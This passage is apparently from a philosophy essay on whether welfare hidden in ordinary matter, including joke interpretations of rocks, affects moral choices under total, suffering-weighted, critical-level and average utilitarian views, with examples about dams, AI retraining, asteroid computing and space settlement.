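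So if welfare tracked the number of bits that matter could erase, the total wouldn't be fixed. A civilisation that saved its energy until the universe was colder could create a hundred times as much welfare, or a hundred times as much suffering. The dam would make little difference, since water eventually warms its surroundings by about the same amount whether it falls freely or drives a turbine. If welfare tracked the bits that matter actually erases, the dam could make more of a difference, because the town might use the electricity to run computers. To compare the river with and without the dam, the council would have to know how many bits a waterfall erases, and that depends on which interpretation of the water it accepts.

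## Does a zero or fixed total drop out of moral decisions?

Even if the total welfare in matter is zero, or is the same whatever the council does, it could still affect whether the council should build the dam, because some moral theories do more than add up welfare.

### What has to stay the same

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. If U(a) is the town's welfare under action a and W(a) is the welfare in matter, building the dam is better than leaving the valley alone by

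[U(build) - U(leave)] + [W(build) - W(leave)].

If W is fixed, the second bracket is zero whether W is 0 or -10^30, so the council need only consider the town. If W is zero today but not fixed, the second bracket may not be zero. A blast that lowered W from 0 to -1,500 would outweigh a gain of 1,000 for the town.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call a theory *separable* if we can compare two outcomes while ignoring the lives they have in common. Total utilitarianism is separable. So is the critical-level view, on which adding a life makes things better only if its welfare is above some set level.

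However, separability lets us ignore only shared lives, and two outcomes can have the same total welfare without sharing the same lives. Suppose the critical level is 1, and the cliff contains one mind at +10 and another at -10. The rubble contains a thousand such pairs. The total is zero in both cases, but the critical-level view subtracts 1 for each life, so the cliff has a value of -2 and the rubble a value of -2,000. A defender of invariance therefore has to show that the number of lives at each level of welfare stays the same, though the minds themselves can differ. Tarsney and Thomas define the background to a choice as the number of lives at each level that will exist whatever we choose, regardless of whose lives they are.

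### When suffering counts for more

Many people think that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. If happiness and suffering in matter both equal S, and suffering counts k times as much, their combined value is S - kS = -(k - 1)S. With k = 2 and S = 500, the combined value is -500, even though the amounts of happiness and suffering are equal.

A negative value can still drop out of a moral decision if it is fixed. But it isn't enough for happiness minus suffering to stay the same, because both could rise together, as they would if the blast increased each from 500 to 2,000.

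| | Happiness | Suffering | Value if they count equally | Value if suffering counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 500 | 500 | 0 | -500 |
| Rubble | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | -2,000 |

If suffering counts double, the blast makes things worse by 1,500, more than the dam's benefit of 1,000. So a council that gives extra weight to suffering can't rely on cancellation, even if cancellation holds under every action. It needs a form of invariance in which the amounts of happiness and suffering are each fixed.

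### Whether one mind's happiness compensates another

Even if suffering gets extra weight, enough happiness can still make up for it. Some people reject this when the happiness belongs to somebody else. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes Peter Singer's description of the view they dislike, on which sentient beings are like containers, and breaking one doesn't matter if we can pour its contents into another. The paper gives the example of Connie, who has enough antivenom to save one of two poison victims. Since the total will be the same whichever she saves, she feels indifferent about the choice, as if neither victim mattered to her individually.

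The same objection applies to the cancellation argument. If a rock contains a woman in agony and her blissful counterpart, their welfare adds up to zero, but the counterpart's bliss does nothing for the woman. This objection gives the council no reason to act if both minds will exist anyway, but it matters if an action creates new pairs.

In an essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines a button that creates one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the torture and the bliss about equally intense. He finds it obvious that nobody should press it, and suspects that at least half of people would agree, though he hasn't surveyed them. Some might refuse only because it is unfair to the tortured mind, and would press a button that created one person who alternated between an hour of torture and two hours of bliss. Tomasik thinks this change makes little difference, because during the hour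 of torture the person would give up all the later bliss to make it stop. By the same reasoning, having a counterpart made of the same atoms wouldn't help the woman in the rock.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that we should measure suffering by how bad it is for the sufferer, not by our own tastes. Someone who hates mushrooms shouldn't conclude that mushrooms are bad for everyone else. Tomasik replies that sufferers have no single scale. In the worst moments of torture, a person would give up any future pleasure for relief, while in a moment of extreme bliss she might accept any future pain to prolong it. He sides with the person being tortured. He also suggests testing whether happiness can compensate for pain by asking whether the sufferer would, at that moment, agree to continue for a later reward. Nobody can ask a mind in a rock, and a joke interpretation of the rock could produce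 either answer.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a stronger conclusion from principles that many people find plausible. It is that some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes the world worse, however many happy lives we add with it. His argument has two main premises:

1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
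2. Enough lives that are only just not worth living can outweigh any number of good lives.

He also assumes that we can compare any two outcomes, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that the correct theory is separable. Suppose one tortured life were at least as good as some number k of slightly bad lives. Then two tortured lives would be at least as good as 2k slightly bad ones, three at least as good as 3k, and so on. This contradicts the first premise, so a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. By the second premise, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh all the happy lives we add. A tortured life is worse than those slightly bad lives, so it outweighs the happy lives too.

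Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, which seems to imply that human extinction would be an improvement. He also doubts that it gains support from stories about a happy city whose prosperity depends on tormenting one child. When he imagines the child in a distant country, with the city's happiness no longer dependent on her misery, he doesn't find it obvious that sparing her is worth destroying the city. He thinks the original story may show only that it is wrong to use a child this way. Nobody uses the minds in a rock, so they are more like the distant child.

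Because the argument assumes separability, tortured minds that exist whatever the council does still drop out of the decision. Mogensen counts whole lives, so his argument doesn't settle how to count a mind with a weight of 2^-1,000,000. But if any fraction of a tortured life outranks any amount of happiness, the council has to choose whichever option gives tortured minds the smaller combined weight, and it can consider the town only to break ties. The calculations about blasting showed only that the weights are roughly fixed, which doesn't help here because even a tiny difference would decide the choice.

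A defender could say that it takes many tortured lives to outrank all happiness. Mogensen shows that his other premises still support a conclusion of this kind without the assumption that every two outcomes are comparable, and the number of tortured lives needed might then be ten billion. In that case, changes of around 2^-1,000,000 in a mind's weight shouldn't matter, unless we count so many overlapping systems that they add up to billions of lives.

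### When a background of zero changes the answer

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average welfare, and it isn't separable. Take a world of 1,000 people, each with a lifetime welfare of 10. Adding another 1,000 people at 5 lowers the average from 10 to 7.5, so it makes things worse. Now suppose matter also contains 10^12 lives at 0 that nobody can change. The same addition then raises the average from about 0.00000001 to about 0.000000015, so it makes things better.

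These background lives add nothing to total welfare and are the same under both actions, yet they reverse the answer. As few as 1,001 of them would be enough. The average would be the same if, as the cancellation argument would suggest, half of the 10^12 lives were at +10 and half at -10, rather than all neutral.

Tarsney and Thomas prove a general result. If X is the group of lives that an action affects and the background lives have an average welfare of c, then

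average of everyone - c = (total welfare of X - c × number in X) / (number in X + number in background).

When the background is large enough, the denominator is nearly the same for every available action, so the best action is the one with the largest numerator. The numerator is the value of X on a critical-level view with the critical level set at c, so average utilitarianism then agrees with that view.

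If happiness and suffering in matter cancel, the average welfare of the minds in matter is zero, and average utilitarianism agrees with total utilitarianism. If their average welfare is -5, then under average utilitarianism it is an improvement to create people at -3, whose lives are miserable but better than average. An average utilitarian therefore needs to know how good or bad the background welfare is, not just that it is fixed.

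Derek Parfit objected to average views because research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children. If rocks contain minds, average views would make geology relevant too. Mogensen counts this kind of dependence as a serious drawback of giving up separability. Tarsney and Thomas also point out that it would allow total utilitarians in another galaxy to manipulate average utilitarians in ours by creating a vast number of creatures with almost no welfare and sending them the evidence. If rocks are full of minds whose welfare cancels out, the total utilitarians could do this without creating any creatures, by convincing the average utilitarians that the minds in rocks exist.

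In some theories that value equality, it also matters how the background's welfare adds up to zero. One theory that Tarsney and Thomas discuss starts with total welfare and subtracts a penalty, which is the average welfare gap between two lives multiplied by the number of lives and by a constant. Suppose the constant is 1/4 and the background is very large. If every background life is at 0, improving a life that is below 0 counts three times as much as improving one that is above 0 by the same amount. If half the background lives are at +10 and half at -10, improvements to lives between those levels all count equally, but adding a new life between them is good only if its welfare is above 2.5. So the right decision can differ between two backgrounds with the same total welfare and the same number of lives.

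### Whether minds in matter count as lives

To calculate an average, we have to decide how many lives there are in matter. Tarsney and Thomas allow a creature to count as a fraction of a life, and they consider a suggestion by the philosopher Shelly Kagan under which a mouse would count as one fiftieth. They note that this seems to conflict with treating everyone equally. That objection is weaker for joke interpretations, where the fraction reflects the degree to which the mind exists.

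If every joke mind counts as a whole life, people are such a small part of the population that the average hardly depends on them. If we count minds by their weights, joke versions of Alice are negligible, since a computer that saves more than 266 bits outweighs all the ways of reading her into the atoms. But very simple computations get far more weight than even the Alice in the computer, so the average could depend mainly on the simplest things we are willing to call lives.

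People who deny that rocks contain such minds avoid this difficulty. If Chalmers is right, a rock contains no human-like lives, so none can affect an average. His view excludes such lives from the calculation under every theory discussed here, whereas cancellation and invariance exclude them only under some.

Most people will be unsure whether matter contains minds. An average utilitarian who is unsure and maximises expected value will usually act as if it doesn't. If the 10^12 lives exist, adding the 1,000 people raises the average by about 0.000000005. If they don't, it lowers the average by 2.5. The addition is therefore bad in expectation unless the probability that matter contains no minds is below about two in a billion. Reflective Disequilibrium (2014), a blog, makes this point about large populations elsewhere in the universe, and adds that the result depends on *causal decision theory*,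 on which only an action's effects matter. Someone who reasons as though her choice also settles what similar people elsewhere will do may reach a different answer.

Using the average view to exclude rocks from moral decisions is risky, because the view can also make other people's welfare nearly irrelevant. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* argues that the average view can depend overwhelmingly on the minuscule probability that the agent is the only being with any welfare, because in that case improving her own life has an enormous effect on the average. The paper leaves open whether this refutes the average view, calls for a special decision theory or supports selfishness.

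Average utilitarians might instead limit which lives they count. One proposal is to count only lives that our actions could causally affect, which would leave out ancient Egyptians and very distant aliens. But the rock will still be there tomorrow, so any minds in it then would still count. Another approach, which economists often use for climate policy, is to average welfare within each period and add up the averages. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* argues against this approach, which wouldn't exclude the rock either, because the minds in the rock exist at the same time as the town.

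### How to treat an AI system with a mind

Suppose an AI system strongly implements a mind whose welfare is -50 when the system runs as it is. The owners could raise it to 0 by retraining the system, which would lower their own welfare by 10.

If J, the system's welfare under joke interpretations, is zero or fixed, a total utilitarian can ignore it. Retraining the system still raises N, its welfare under natural interpretations, by 50, so the owners should retrain it. We can't infer anything about N from the fact that J makes no difference.

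To dismiss N by cancellation, the owners would have to show that an equally simple happy interpretation fits the system equally well. They can't show this with an argument about rocks. If they claim that every interpretation has such a counterpart, they face the problem of the man with the kidney stone again.

Ignorance is a more plausible excuse, since nobody knows for certain how an AI system feels, if it feels anything. But researchers can examine its behaviour and internal activity, as Han and colleagues did with the model in the emoji maze, to get some evidence about which states might be bad for it, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about sand.

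The owners could deny that the right computation is enough for a mind. If they are right, neither the AI system nor the rock has a mind merely because of the computations we can find in it. But this is an objection to computationalism, and they would have to defend it without appealing to cancellation or invariance. They could also accept Chalmers's conditions, which exclude the rock's supposed minds but might include the AI system.

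Average utilitarianism gives the same advice about retraining, because retraining improves a mind that will exist anyway. When the number of lives doesn't change, the average rises whenever the total does, whatever the background. But the background can change the advice about creating new AI minds. If people have a welfare of 10 and the new minds would have a welfare of 5, adding them lowers the average in a world without background lives and raises it in a world with enough lives at zero. So an AI company that adopted the average view would have to consider rocks when deciding whether to create new minds.

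### Turning matter into computers

A company plans to turn an asteroid into computers that will run two minds, one with a welfare of +100 and the other -30. The project won't change the total welfare already in the asteroid's matter. Under total utilitarianism, the project is worth +70. If suffering counts four times as much as happiness, it is worth 100 - 120 = -20. If the second mind's life is bad enough to count as tortured, Mogensen's conclusion rules the project out even if the company adds a billion happy minds. The fixed background welfare doesn't affect any of these verdicts, but the three views still differ on how to weigh the minds the company would create.

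Under a separable theory, we can ignore the asteroid itself if converting it doesn't change the lives under joke interpretations and if the simplest physical processes have no welfare. The first condition holds only if we count systems in a way that doesn't treat one asteroid as a million separate objects, each with its own minds. If positive and negative welfare cancelled exactly whatever we did, we could ignore these lives under total utilitarianism, but not under a view that gives suffering extra weight.

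The second condition fails if, as Tomasik suspects, ordinary physics has some faint welfare. In his essay on physics at Reducing Suffering, he points out that the energy we could harness in space may already involve suffering, and so may not be "dead". Say the asteroid's physical processes have a welfare of -200 now and would have a welfare of -150 if it were converted into a computer. Conversion would then improve things by 50 before anyone ran a program. If the figures were reversed, it would make things worse by 50. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and cancellation among joke interpretations can't settle it.

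### Settling space

Many more lives are at stake if people settle other planets. A total utilitarian can still ignore a fixed amount of welfare in matter and ask whether the settlers and their descendants will have good lives. Someone who accepts Mogensen's conclusion has to ask whether any of those people will be tortured. Mogensen cites an estimate that we should expect 10^28 future people. If only one in a billion were tortured, that would be 10^19 people.

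For an average utilitarian, the background affects how much the future matters. Tarsney and Thomas calculate what the present generation should sacrifice to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent a large future population from existing. They assume 10^10 present people with a welfare of 1, 10^17 future people with a welfare of 2, a 50% risk of catastrophe and background lives with an average welfare of 0. We can use their results to work out how much of its welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

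| Background lives | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000002% |
| 10^13 | 0.0004% |
| 10^20 | 2% |

Total utilitarianism also gives 2%, whatever the background. The case for settling space could therefore depend on how many lives there are in matter, even though settlement wouldn't change any of them.

Average utilitarians may reach this result even without counting rocks. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and that their average welfare was probably close to zero. Minds in matter would make more difference if settlement succeeded on the largest scale, because past animals would then be few compared with the future population. Bostrom has estimated that an interstellar civilisation could support 10^52 lives of a hundred years each.

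A large background also makes the absolute effect of each choice on average welfare smaller. Reflective Disequilibrium notes that someone who gives weight to both average welfare and other concerns might therefore focus on the other concerns. A promise to leave a planet untouched could then outweigh the value of settling it, although the average view alone would still favour settlement.

Tomasik thinks that if simple physics has welfare that people can change, his fellow suffering reducers might look more favourably on a spacefaring civilisation. They usually worry that it would fill an empty universe with minds that can suffer. But if the universe is already full of suffering, intelligent beings might find a way to reduce it. Altruists who care mainly about happiness might instead want to make physics more active. If the amounts of happiness and suffering in physics are both fixed, neither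 group can achieve its aim there, and both have reason to support or oppose settlement only because of the minds that settlers would create or prevent.
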